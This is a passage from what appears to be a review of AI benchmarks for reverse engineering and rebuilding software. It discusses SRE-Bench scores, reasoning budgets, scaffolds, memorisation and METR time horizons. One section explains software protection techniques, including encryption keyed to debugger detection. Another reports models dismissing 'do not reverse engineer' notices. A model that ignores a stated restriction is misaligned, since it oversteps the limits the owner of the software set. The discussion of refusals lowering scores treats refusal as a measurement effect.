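| Pass@4, all binaries | 99.2% | 98.1% | 68.7% | 61.8% |
| Pass@1, compressor | 99.6% | 99.6% | 93.8% | 99.6% |
| Pass@1, network protocol | 94.5% | 89.8% | 94.1% | 98.4% |
| Pass@1, malware | 88.3% | 83.6% | 20.3% | 8.2% |
| Pass@1, game | 68.4% | 53.5% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
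| Pass@1, firmware | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 100% |

The fifth model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, with 56.8% on pass@1 and 72.5% on pass@4.

Sol and Mythos 5.1 each solved about half the binaries overall. They solved nearly all the compressor and protocol binaries but failed most of the malware and game ones. Mythos even beat Astra on the protocol. The top two models' lead over the others therefore comes almost entirely from the malware and the game. With a different mix of domains, Mythos could have scored near 100% or near zero.

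The gap between Astra's scores with safeguards (57%) and without them (88%) narrows when the comparison is limited to the compressor, protocol and malware binaries, which account for all its graded public runs. On these, it solved 82% of attempts in the public setting and 94% without safeguards. The scaffold, the limits and the safeguards all changed together, so any of them could explain the remaining gap.

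OpenAI reports the same 88.0% and 99.2% for Astra. These are the shares of binaries on which Astra completed all six tasks, though OpenAI describes them as shares of "tasks". Astra completed 97.0% of individual tasks on average.

A table of cybersecurity results in the same announcement lists SRE-Bench scores of 88.0% for Astra and 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. These scores aren't comparable, because Astra's comes from the setting without safeguards, while Opus 5's matches its result in the public setting. The setting can change a model's score substantially, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 31.5% in one and 55.8% in the other.

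Opus 5.5's result also depended on how clearly the task described the grading. Its pass@1 score rose from 76.3% to 82.1%, the figure in the table, after Spence and colleagues added one sentence to the malware instructions explaining how the grader judged the cleanup. If the whole gain came from malware, almost a quarter of all malware attempts changed from failures to successes. Mythos 5.1's score rose only from 53.3% to 53.9% with the same change. Opus 5.5 had therefore probably failed some attempts because it misunderstood the assignment, while Mythos had more trouble with the program itself.

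### How reliable a single attempt is

A pass@4 of 99.2% means that Astra solved all but two of the binaries at least once. It did not solve them every time.

| Successful attempts, of four | Binaries | Total successes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 191 | 764 |
| 3 | 33 | 99 |
| 2 | 23 | 46 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 262 | 922 |

Astra succeeded in 922 of its 1,048 attempts, a single-attempt success rate of 88.0%. It solved 191 of the 262 binaries (73%) every time. On another 69, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others with the same file and instructions.

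Astra's 88% average success rate is a poor guide to how it will do on any particular binary, because some were easy for it and others were consistently difficult. If every attempt had an independent 88% chance of success, Astra would have solved about 157 binaries in all four attempts and would almost certainly have solved each of the rest at least once. It actually solved more than 157 in all four attempts, but failed every attempt on some others. On the Rust version of the game, it succeeded in only 36% of attempts, although it solved 15 of the 16 binaries at least once.

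An analyst could get a 99% success rate from four attempts only by picking out a correct one without the private grader. Picking one of the four at random gives 88%, the same as a single attempt. Spence and colleagues did not test whether the agent could identify a correct answer itself, but they suggest an experiment in which it would submit one of its four answers before seeing any grades.

Choosing is probably easier in some domains than in others. An agent working on the compressor can compress files of its own and check that its decoder restores them. The game has no such simple check, because the hidden behaviours produce no visible sign. Of Astra's 126 failed attempts, one was on the compressor and 81 were on the game. This fits the idea that agents do better when they can check their work, but the game may just be harder.

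### Names, optimisation and programming language

Stripping lowers weaker models' scores the most. In the public runs, the four lowest-scoring models lost between 50% and 71% of their score. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 lost 10% to 15%, and Astra lost almost nothing. Spence and colleagues suggest that weaker models rely on function and variable names to work out what a program does, while stronger ones rely more on the instructions.

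Stripping can also raise the cost of a successful run. In two runs published by Vals AI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved an unoptimised, dynamically linked Rust version of the compressor. It took 203 steps and $34 with names, and 380 steps and $137 without them. A single pair of runs could differ by chance, but one would expect the stripped version to take more steps and cost more.

Optimisation and static linking, which usually make a human analyst's job harder, had almost no effect on the scores of the four strongest models. Optimisation lowered the weaker models' scores by 17% to 41%.

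Optimisation changes the form of the code but not its behaviour, so an agent that understood the behaviour would be unaffected. An agent that only matched familiar patterns should, if anything, do worse when optimisation breaks them up. Insensitivity to optimisation therefore doesn't support Columbia DAPLab's inference that agents match patterns and don't reason about what the code means. The weak models, which are sensitive to both names and optimisation, fit that description better than the strong ones.

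Most models scored higher on programs in C than on those in Rust or Go. Decompilers produce C-like output, and Rust and Go compilers add supporting code that an analyst has to recognise and ignore. Astra seemed to be an exception, with its highest public score on Go and its lowest on C.

That exception largely disappears once the game is included. Leaving out the few firmware binaries, Astra's pass@1 without safeguards was 90% on C and 82% on Rust. Also leaving out the game, it was 90% on C and 98% on both Rust and Go. Astra's unusual public ranking therefore seems to result from its refusing every version of the game, which it found especially hard in Rust.

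### How protection works

Protection changes a binary so that it behaves as before but is harder to study. Spence and colleagues wrote 27,000 lines of protection code, with 44 mechanisms that they can combine. They borrowed ideas from commercial products but designed their own versions, more than half of which have no public equivalent.

Their basic method is encryption. The file on disk contains scrambled code, which the program unscrambles when it runs. In the simplest version, the program unscrambles everything at the start, so an analyst who copies its memory at the right moment gets all the code. Harder versions unscramble small pieces as the program needs them and then scramble them again, so an analyst can copy much less at any one time.

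Other mechanisms try to detect observation. An ordinary program might check for a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so that someone can inspect it, and exit if it finds one. An analyst can often defeat this by removing the check. In SRE-Bench, the result of the check instead helps form the encryption key. If someone is inspecting the program, the key is wrong and the code remains unreadable, with no error message.

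Some versions also get part of the key from a licence server, so the file does not contain everything needed to read it. Others include misleading text for analysts to find. Part of the protection code runs on a made-up processor simulated in software, so standard decompilers cannot translate it directly.

These protections don't make analysis impossible, because the computer must eventually receive readable instructions to run the program. Spence and colleagues say the protections are meant only to make analysis take more work.

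Spence and colleagues also tried asking AI systems not to reverse engineer some binaries, using harmless notices that the binaries displayed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised almost immediately that the notices had no force. One notice even made the task easier by drawing attention to the protected part of the program. The researchers call this a negative result and leave the notices out of the benchmark.

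### What protection does to scores and costs

In the public runs, protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 and reduced every model except Sol and Astra to 0.33 or less. Astra lost only 0.10 points. For Sol, the protected versions that unscrambled everything at the start were the easiest, and those that continuously checked for observation or ran more logic on a server were generally the hardest. The other models' scores were too close to zero, or to six in Astra's case, to show which versions were harder.

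On the C version of the compressor, Sol solved the optimised, stripped, statically linked binary for $33. With the simplest protection, it again completed all six tasks, for $52. With one of the strictest, it completed none, and the run cost $59. It solved another licensed version, but that run cost $122 and used 472 of the 500 steps allowed.

Protection makes an agent do more work even when it doesn't stop the agent. The next table shows each model's total spending divided by the number of tasks it completed.

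| Model | Cost per completed task, unprotected | Cost per completed task, protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.15 | $3.18 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.52 | $22.39 | 3.4 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $7.22 | $66.98 | 9.3 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $6.93 | $105.79 | 15.3 times |

The figures for the last two models are unstable because those models completed only 42 and 35 tasks on protected binaries. Still, protection made analysis prohibitively expensive with Fable 5.1 but added about a dollar per task with Astra, which had the smallest increase of the four models and was also the cheapest on unprotected binaries.

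Fable 5.1's collapse is harder to explain than it first appears. Its average score fell from 5.33 to 0.32 in the public runs. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. But without safeguards or caps, Mythos did almost as well on protected binaries as on unprotected ones:

| Pass@1 without safeguards or caps | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
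| GPT-6 Astra | 88.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 51.8% |

This comparison is imperfect because the public scores give partial credit, while these count only complete solutions. The unprotected column also includes builds that are easier than the protected ones were before protection was added. Fable's 5.33 is somewhat inflated because it must leave out some malware binaries. Fable averaged only 0.19 on malware, too low for a complete set of graded runs to average 5.33.

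But these details cannot account for a fall to nearly zero. Mythos solved almost all of the protected compressor and protocol binaries, so it could get through the protection. Something about the public setting must have prevented Fable from doing the same. Fable doesn't seem to have run out of steps, since it spent about $29 per protected binary, less than the average for its graded runs. It may have given up too early in the simpler scaffold, or its safeguards may have interfered without stopping the run. Spence and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately. The near-zero public scores on protected binaries therefore don't establish the limit of what the underlying models can do.

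### Limits of the benchmark

Spence and colleagues acknowledge that 19 programs is a small number, and those programs are based on only five designs. The 262 binaries are useful for measuring the effect of stripping or protection, because everything else about the program stays the same. They are less useful for showing how an agent would handle a sixth design. The large differences between the existing five suggest that its performance would be hard to predict.

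The programs are also small compared with large commercial systems, which have hundreds of thousands or millions of lines. Spence and colleagues could not easily build programs of that size because every line has to be new. They describe their protection code as an early version, so success against it does not guarantee success against a mature commercial product.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* does not report how many binaries a human expert would solve, or how long it would take, so there are no human scores for comparison. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compared people and agents using the same grading rubric, but on two compact challenges that excluded running the program. Its authors warn against applying the results to all security work, and they can't stand in for human scores on programs of SRE-Bench's size.

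SRE-Bench has several authors who work at companies whose models they tested. The best scores come from internal runs that outsiders can't repeat, on binaries they can't inspect. Keeping the programs secret is a reasonable way to prevent contamination, and automatic grading leaves little room for favouritism once a run is finished. But the scaffold, instructions and settings clearly affected the results, and readers have to trust that the team chose them fairly for each company.

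Newer models have come out since these runs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. No SRE-Bench scores for either family seem to have appeared by early December. Newer models can gain little on pass@4, since Astra failed on only two binaries. They could still improve on the 71 binaries that Astra did not solve every time, and the public versions could improve by refusing less often.

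## Experiments that separate skill from memory, budget and tooling

A model's score depends partly on whether the program was in its training data, how large its reasoning budget was and which scaffold it ran in. Several teams have changed one of these and kept the rest roughly the same. Their evidence on budgets and scaffolds is fairly good, but the evidence on memory is thinner because researchers can't remove a trained model's memory of a program.

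### Three compressors

Spence and colleagues argue that even slight familiarity with a program distorts a test of reverse engineering. An agent that recognises a binary as a version of gzip, a common compression tool, already knows what most of the code is for. In many other security tasks, by contrast, prior exposure is a problem only if the model has seen the exact answer.

They tested this on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 with three compressors, each in the same eight unprotected builds. The first is a new, private program of about 1,100 lines. The second is a gzip variant that differs from the public version in about 200 lines. The third is SRE-Bench's own compressor, which is private and has 12,000 to 21,000 lines, depending on the language.

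| Compressor | Model | Builds solved (of 8) | Average score (of 6) | Cost per build | Minutes per build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 6.00 | $0.90 | 4.5 |
| Small, private | GPT-5.5 | 8 | 6.00 | $1.60 | 7.0 |
| Altered gzip | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 6.00 | $2.19 | 9.9 |
| Altered gzip | GPT-5.5 | 8 | 6.00 | $2.78 | 10.8 |
| Large, private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 5.62 | $31.45 | 94.6 |
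| Large, private | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 3.75 | $24.37 | 97.4 |

Spence and colleagues report that the large program took 10 to 30 times as much money and time as the other two. The figures in the table give a range of 9 to 35 times for cost.

Neither model had seen either of the two private programs, so the large one's extra difficulty must come from its length and design. The result also shows secrecy alone doesn't make a program hard, which is a warning for benchmarks that use small programs and rely on their being new.

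Learning about the effect of memory requires comparing the altered gzip with the large private compressor, but the two differ in more than familiarity. Spence and colleagues don't give the total length of the gzip variant, so some of the gap may be due to size. The private compressor's many stages also make it harder by design. A model may remember gzip's source code, or it may know the file format from the many published descriptions. Only remembering the source code is contamination in the usual sense, but either would make the task easier.

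The experiment shows that an agent can handle a lightly changed public program about as easily as a tiny new one, but not how much of that ease comes from remembered code. A cleaner test would use two compressors of equal length and difficulty, one public for years and the other secret.

It also covers only one kind of program and two models from one company. The eight builds come from the same source code, so they are not independent trials. Even if they were, two equally good models would differ by as much as seven successes to three about 12% of the time. The evidence for a gap between the large program and the other two is much stronger than the evidence for a gap between the models.

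Testing stronger models would require a measure other than success rate. GPT-6 Astra solves the large compressor on nearly every attempt, so its success rate could hardly differ across the three programs, though its costs might.

### A forced change of language

ProgramBench and MirrorCode use public programs, so their builders have had to look for indirect signs of recall.

Yang and colleagues reran ProgramBench with a rule that the replacement must be written in a different programming language from the original. If a model had been reproducing the original source code from memory, the rule should have lowered its score. Scores dropped noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models scored about the same as before.

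The rule also changed the agents' choice of language, with Python's share of the replacements rising from 36% to 51%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are bad at choosing the language they work best in, so a forced switch can lead a model to use one it handles better.

A later study, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the split between the companies. It found that GPT-5.6 models working alone on ProgramBench wrote Python for 86% to 92% of tasks, whatever the original language. Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 tried to use the original language in 69% to 82% of tasks.

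None of the original programs is written in Python. If the GPT models in the launch tests had the same habit as their successors, the rule hardly affected them, and their results are weak evidence about recall. Something else would then have to explain their improvement. Perhaps the new instruction made the agents plan more carefully.

Opus 4.7 is in both studies, and the rule would have forced it to switch languages on most tasks. It may have dropped because it had been relying on remembered code, or because it writes better Rust and Go than whatever it used instead. Separating these explanations would require measuring how well the model writes each language on programs it has never seen.

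When a GPT model rebuilds a Rust program in Python, it can't be copying the Rust text line by line, so verbatim recall does not explain its score.

### MirrorCode's screen and its Ada tasks

Epoch AI checked MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that passed this check and failed to rebuild programs that showed evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, though it may have contributed, and expects the same abilities to carry over to unseen code.

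Program size could also explain this reassuring pattern. Models are more likely to memorise famous programs, which are often large. If the memorised programs in MirrorCode were also the biggest, models may have failed on them because of their size, and memory could still have helped with the smaller ones.

MirrorCode also assigns the language, so an agent can't choose the one it knows best. Epoch AI's leaderboard score combines results in two languages, generally Go and the much rarer Ada. If the second-hand figure of 64% for Claude Fable 5 comes from this leaderboard, the model solved at least roughly 28% of attempts in the second language, even if it solved every attempt in the first. So a leading model can probably rebuild at least some medium or large programs in a language it has seen few examples of.

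### Remembering a design

Success in Ada makes copying unlikely, since few of these programs have an Ada version to copy, but it doesn't rule out recall. A model can remember how a program works without remembering its text. For example, a programmer who has read order_total, the shipping function from the first section, may recall that an order of exactly 50 dollars ships free, and could use that fact in Ada as easily as in C.

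*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) tests for this kind of memory in single functions. The researchers gave a model the heading of a function from its training data and asked for the rest. A coding agent ran the model's version, the original, and a version by a reference model, and compared their behaviour. The reference model provides a baseline, because code written independently can behave the same way. The researchers found memorised logic that text comparisons had missed. If MirrorCode's screen checks only for verbatim text, it could miss such cases too.

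The functions in that study are far smaller than the programs in these benchmarks, and nobody knows how much of the design of a 16,000-line program a model retains. Even partial memory could help. An agent that remembered the two commands reportedly missing from seqtk's documentation would have a large advantage on the seqtk task in ProgramBench, and changing the language would not remove that advantage.

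A model that has seen a program's source code can't necessarily rebuild it. FFmpeg, SQLite and the PHP interpreter are among the most widely published programs in the world, so the models tested at ProgramBench's launch had almost certainly seen their code, yet they could not reproduce any of the three. Most experienced programmers would also have trouble reproducing code they once read.

These failures show that exposure isn't enough, but it may still help. A model might fail on FFmpeg despite remembering parts of it, and succeed on a smaller program because of what it remembers. Recall seems unlikely to explain most of the success at rebuilding programs, because the replacement is often in another language and models often fail on famous code. It could still explain a large share of the success on particular tasks, and none of these experiments measures that share.

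### Thinking for longer

The effect of a budget is easier to measure. Spence and colleagues tested the same models on the same binaries at several levels of reasoning effort in their runs without safeguards or caps. The table shows the share of binaries solved in a single attempt, with the average number of output tokens per attempt in brackets.

| Effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
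|---|---|---|---|
| Low | not run | 53.1% (118,000) | 52.3% (21,000) |
| Medium | 5.8% (29,000) | 59.9% (143,000) | 72.2% (34,000) |
| High | 16.7% (71,000) | 66.8% (170,000) | 74.7% (39,000) |
| Extra high | 41.2% (143,000) | 77.9% (240,000) | 77.7% (43,000) |
| Maximum | 55.8% (242,000) | 82.1% (321,000) | 88.0% (70,000) |

Sol's success rate rose almost tenfold between medium and maximum effort, where it used about eight times as many tokens. Someone who tested it only at medium effort would have concluded that it could barely do the work.

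All-or-nothing scoring somewhat exaggerates the change. Counted task by task, Sol's score rose about 5.6 times, from 14.9% at medium effort to 83.9% at maximum.

Extra effort was also a better use of tokens than extra attempts. Four medium-effort attempts by Sol used about 116,000 tokens in total and solved only 8.8% of binaries at least once. One attempt at extra-high effort used 143,000 tokens and solved 41.2%. For Astra, four low-effort attempts solved 67.2% of binaries at least once, while one maximum-effort attempt solved 88.0% with fewer tokens.

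Setting names mean different things at different companies. At "medium", Opus 5.5 wrote five times as many tokens as Sol, so comparing the two at the same setting does not compare them at equal budgets.

The token counts allow a fairer comparison. Sol at high effort and Astra at maximum effort each used about 70,000 tokens per attempt, but Sol solved 16.7% of the binaries and Astra solved 88.0%. Sol at extra-high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium effort both used 143,000 tokens, and they solved 41.2% and 59.9%. These matches are approximate because different companies' models divide text into tokens differently, and the counts leave out the text a model reads. But the gap of 71 percentage points between Sol and Astra, both OpenAI models, is far too large for that to explain, so Astra is much better at this work even with a similar token budget.

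### Training and a workflow

*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a separate group from the ProgramBench team, changed both the model and the scaffold, so improvements from each can be compared on the same benchmark.

They first built 1,648 practice tasks in the style of ProgramBench from open-source projects, leaving out any project that an existing coding benchmark uses. A DeepSeek model attempted the tasks, and the team kept its more successful runs. They then trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, to imitate those runs. Because they excluded benchmark projects, the extra training shouldn't have taught the model the answers, although its original training may have included some of them.

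Their second change was a workflow called Program-Agent. In an ordinary scaffold, one long session does everything, and the agent may forget what it learned early on. Program-Agent splits the work as follows:

1. An analyst explores the original program and writes down how it behaves. It can't edit any code.
2. An implementer writes the replacement from those notes, without access to the original.
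3. The analyst runs both programs, compares them and lists the differences.
4. The implementer fixes the listed problems, and the last two steps repeat, up to five rounds of implementation in all.

Each stage starts in a fresh session and receives only the written notes. If the program doesn't compile after a round and a retry also fails, the workflow returns to the last version that worked.

The table shows the average share of ProgramBench's hidden tests that each combination passed. The ordinary scaffold is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run with other companies' models.

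| Model | Claude Code | Program-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34.87% | 55.71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 42.84% | 56.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.68% | 58.97% |

Training alone added 8 percentage points and the workflow alone added 21. Together they added barely more than the workflow alone, so the two improvements seem to overlap. Perhaps the training taught the model to do some of what the workflow requires.

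DeepSeek's model gained only 1.3 points from the workflow, which could be chance. When Samway and colleagues repeated full runs of ProgramBench with other models, the average score over all 200 programs had a standard deviation of up to 1.4 points. The gain may be so small because this model already checks and revises its work without being told to.

The trained Qwen model's score depended heavily on the number of implementation rounds. It passed 43.49% of tests with one round, almost the same as in Claude Code, then 54.13% with three and 56.25% with five. Dividing the work between an analyst and an implementer therefore achieved little on its own for this model. Nearly all the gain came from comparing the programs and going back to fix the differences. Without a test in which Claude Code is made to keep checking for as long, the effect of the workflow can't be separated from that of its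 extra computation.

*ProgramGym* notes that both Qwen versions beat Claude Opus 4.7's 50.9%, but Opus 4.7 got that score in mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler scaffold, at its default settings. The comparison shows that a good setup can make up for a weaker model, but not that the Qwen model is better.

None of this did much to increase the number of complete rebuilds. Three of the four Qwen combinations each resolved one program out of 200, and the trained model in Claude Code resolved none. In Claude Code, training raised the model's average but cut the number of programs it almost resolved from seven to three. These counts are small, but a higher average doesn't necessarily mean more nearly finished programs.

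### Teams of agents

In October 2026, Samway and colleagues, mostly from the AI company Cohere, published the most detailed study so far of how to spend money on a ProgramBench task. They tested teams of AI agents in which a lead agent divides the work among workers, which report back when they finish. The researchers varied which stage the lead delegated (planning, writing code or checking it), which models filled each role, and the number of workers.

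Most of the experiments use three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna from most to least expensive, all at medium effort. The next table shows results for teams led by Sol, averaged over three runs of all 200 tasks. The lead waits for its workers to finish before continuing. A perfect score is 100.

| Setup | Average score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sol alone, basic instructions | 52.1 | $0.24 |
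| Sol alone, told to plan, build and check | 57.7 | $0.38 |
| Sol workers plan | 63.4 | $1.12 |
| Sol workers write code | 59.6 | $0.78 |
| Sol workers check | 60.0 | $1.07 |
| Sol workers do all three | 63.1 | $2.29 |
| Luna workers plan | 60.1 | $0.40 |
| Luna workers write code | 56.4 | $0.43 |

Teams beat single agents, but better instructions to a single agent accounted for about half of the improvement from the first row to the best one. Those instructions added 14 cents to the cost of each task, and using the best team added another 74 cents.

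Planning was the best job to delegate. A team whose workers only planned did as well as one whose workers did everything, at half the cost. Planning here mostly means running the original program to see how it behaves. In a separate test with Luna workers, each planner ran the original about seven times regardless of team size, so the total rose from 15 runs with two planners to 109 with sixteen, and the lead's reports grew accordingly.

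Teams that added coders and checkers gained little new information and stopped improving beyond four workers. This fits the earlier finding that agents in ProgramBench tend to stop before they have discovered everything they need to know.

It also explains why cheap planners are good value. Luna planners raised Sol's score by 2.4 points for about two cents per task, because Sol could act on their findings and still write the code itself. When Luna workers wrote the code, the result was slightly worse than when Sol worked alone.

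These results depend on the task. Commit0, the benchmark in which models fill in the functions of existing Python libraries, already supplies most of the plan, and workers were most useful there for writing code.

The results of using a team of agents also depend on the model. With basic instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 hardly ever delegated, so its team scored the same as a single agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily, but its teams did no better than it did alone and cost about twice as much. The instructions that helped Sol so much did not help Opus 4.7, whose single-agent score went from about 51 to 49 in one run with each set of instructions.

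Giving agents more tools can lower their scores. When Samway and colleagues let agents message each other while working, Sol teams scored the same as without messaging, but Luna teams lost 4 to 7 points. The harness rejected about half of the Luna workers' messages, usually because the workers had put the recipient's name in the wrong field or addressed an agent that didn't exist.

Samway and colleagues kept every GPT-5.6 model at medium effort, so their results don't show how well one agent could do with a higher effort setting and a team's budget. The single Sol agent cost 38 cents per task, and a team cost up to six times that. Sol's results on SRE-Bench suggest that one agent might do considerably better under those conditions.

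### A separate controller

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) went further in controlling the budget in *Thinking Before Thinking*, which Meta published on 30 September. They studied the decisions an agent makes about its own work, such as whether to repair a draft, start again or stop. Most agents make these decisions while doing the task, but Dahal and colleagues assigned them to a separate controller, an approach they call meta-reasoning.

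In each cycle, the controller updates a short summary of what the run has achieved, proposes several next steps, and weighs them against the remaining budget. It then assigns the chosen step to one or more workers, along with any earlier results they need. The full results stay in storage, where the controller can look them up.

The comparison system is a "direct control" agent with the same workers. It chooses each step in a single model call, after reading the whole history of the run. Every system was limited to 1,200 model calls per program, including the controller's own calls. The table shows the average share of ProgramBench tests passed.

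| Scaffold | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 57.6% | 64.7% | 42.0% |
| The vendor's coding agent | 58.0% | 65.5% | not run |
| Direct control | 63.7% | 65.3% | 46.9% |
| Meta-reasoning | 71.5% | 67.2% | 48.7% |

Meta-reasoning scored highest with every model, but its lead over direct control was large only with GPT-5.5. With the other models it led by just under two points, which could be due to chance. It also led on three reasoning benchmarks, by about four points on average, so the whole effect is less likely to be luck.

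Direct control and meta-reasoning had the same call allowance, but with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after using about 18% of it, while meta-reasoning used nearly all of it. Meta-reasoning's advantage with this model may therefore come largely from not stopping early. Raising the allowance from 400 calls to 1,200 lifted the meta-reasoning score from 64.1% to 71.5%, while direct control stayed near 64% because it left most of the extra calls unused.

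Persistence is only part of the explanation, however. As the call allowance grew, direct control with Opus 4.8 went from using 376 calls to 768, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. Meta-reasoning's score rose from 56.6% to 67.2%. It did worse than direct control at 400 calls because the controller's deliberation used up calls that would have helped more if the workers had made them.

Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the new controller only as a whole. Their results don't show whether the separate stages, the short summary or the stored results made the difference. They also note that calls vary in length, so two agents that make the same number of calls may differ in cost.

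### What a score belongs to

In Dahal and colleagues' table, Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by seven points in mini-SWE-agent but trails it by four with meta-reasoning. The models, programs and call allowances are the same, so which model is better at rebuilding programs depends on the scaffold. A simple, standard scaffold makes results easier to compare, but it also favours models that happen to work well without help.

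A score therefore applies to a model with a particular setup and budget, but the model still matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro's best result in the same table is well below GPT-5.5's worst. In the team study, a Terra lead with Luna workers still trailed Sol working alone. Differences in token budgets can't explain Astra's lead over Sol on SRE-Bench.

Large gaps between models usually persist when the setup changes, but small ones often don't. On ProgramBench, changing the scaffold shifted the scores of the three models in Dahal and colleagues' study by between 2.5 and 14 points, and the untrained Qwen model's score by 21. If two companies each test their own model in their own scaffold, a ten-point gap is weak evidence of which model is stronger, and weaker still if one company also used a higher effort setting.

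If an agent rebuilds a program without cheating, its model can do that task with that much help, though we still don't know how much it relied on memory. A failure shows only that one combination of model, scaffold and budget fell short. For example, Sol failed on 94% of SRE-Bench's binaries at medium effort but solved more than half of them at maximum effort.

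## What rebuilding thousands of lines shows about an agent

People often treat a successful rebuild as evidence that an agent can do much more than that one task. The newsletter Import AI (2026) covered MirrorCode under a headline about AIs completing week-long programming tasks, and cited Claude Opus 4.7's near-perfect rebuild of the 16,000-line gotree. To conclude from this that AI can do weeks of engineering, one must assume that a long program is hard to rebuild, that a person would need weeks to do it, that the job resembles ordinary engineering, and that the new code is as good as an engineer's. The evidence is better for the first two assumptions than for the last two.

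### Size and difficulty

Lines of code measure only a program's length, and the total depends on what one counts. Import AI gives 61,000 lines for Pkl, a configuration language from Apple and one of MirrorCode's targets. Tom Adamczewski, who develops MirrorCode, put it at roughly 100,000 on Epoch AI's podcast.

Difficulty depends more on how the parts of a program fit together than on how many lines it has. METR faces the same issue when it measures the length of a task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once.

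At 40 hours a week, Epoch AI's estimate of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree comes to 2 to 17 hours for each of its 40 commands. The commands presumably share the code that reads, stores and prints evolutionary trees, so rebuilding gotree is somewhere between 40 short tasks and one long one.

An interpreter is harder to divide into independent parts. Suppose an agent stores every number as a decimal approximation, then learns days later that the original handles large whole numbers exactly. It has to revise arithmetic, comparisons, printing and everything else that uses numbers.

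Models have rebuilt at least one long program whose parts interact. Adamczewski said before MirrorCode's launch that the hardest program models could definitely complete was a converter for Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The original converter has about 16,000 lines of C. An asterisk in Markdown can start a list, mark emphasis or just be an asterisk, depending on what surrounds it, so an agent can't handle each rule separately. But the converter follows an unusually exact written standard, which must have helped.

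### How long a person would take

Epoch AI's figure for gotree is an estimate, and nobody seems to have timed an engineer on either that program or the Markdown converter. Adamczewski said that MirrorCode's human times in general "are guesses" with no data behind them, and he called his own figure of several weeks for the Markdown converter extremely speculative.

METR's time-horizon method starts by timing people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The curve has this form:

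```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the value of *t* at which the agent succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, so MirrorCode's 19-day run doesn't imply a 19-day horizon.

A horizon also summarises results across many tasks, and gotree is only one task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model may therefore be able to rebuild one program that would take a person weeks, yet fail every time on another that would take just as long.

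Extending this method to weeks is difficult. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate for gotree is 80 to 680 hours, which is 5 to 42 times that limit. MirrorCode was partly an attempt to supply longer tasks. A METR employee, commenting on the April forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, said that MirrorCode had turned out to be less representative of METR's existing tasks, and that models seemed to have solved part of it while it was still in development. Another commenter said that collecting even the existing, incomplete set of human timings had taken several researcher-years.

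On 20 November, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the report adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information for the main figures: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

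These figures are second-hand, but METR's tasks cover several kinds of technical work, so the figures make the claim about time more believable than gotree alone could. They support an estimate of about one week, the low end of what people claim from the MirrorCode results.

Exact horizon lengths are still uncertain, even for tasks that people have attempted. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people's times typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

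Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A task length given in weeks doesn't show how much harder the work is for a model.

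### A working program as a specification

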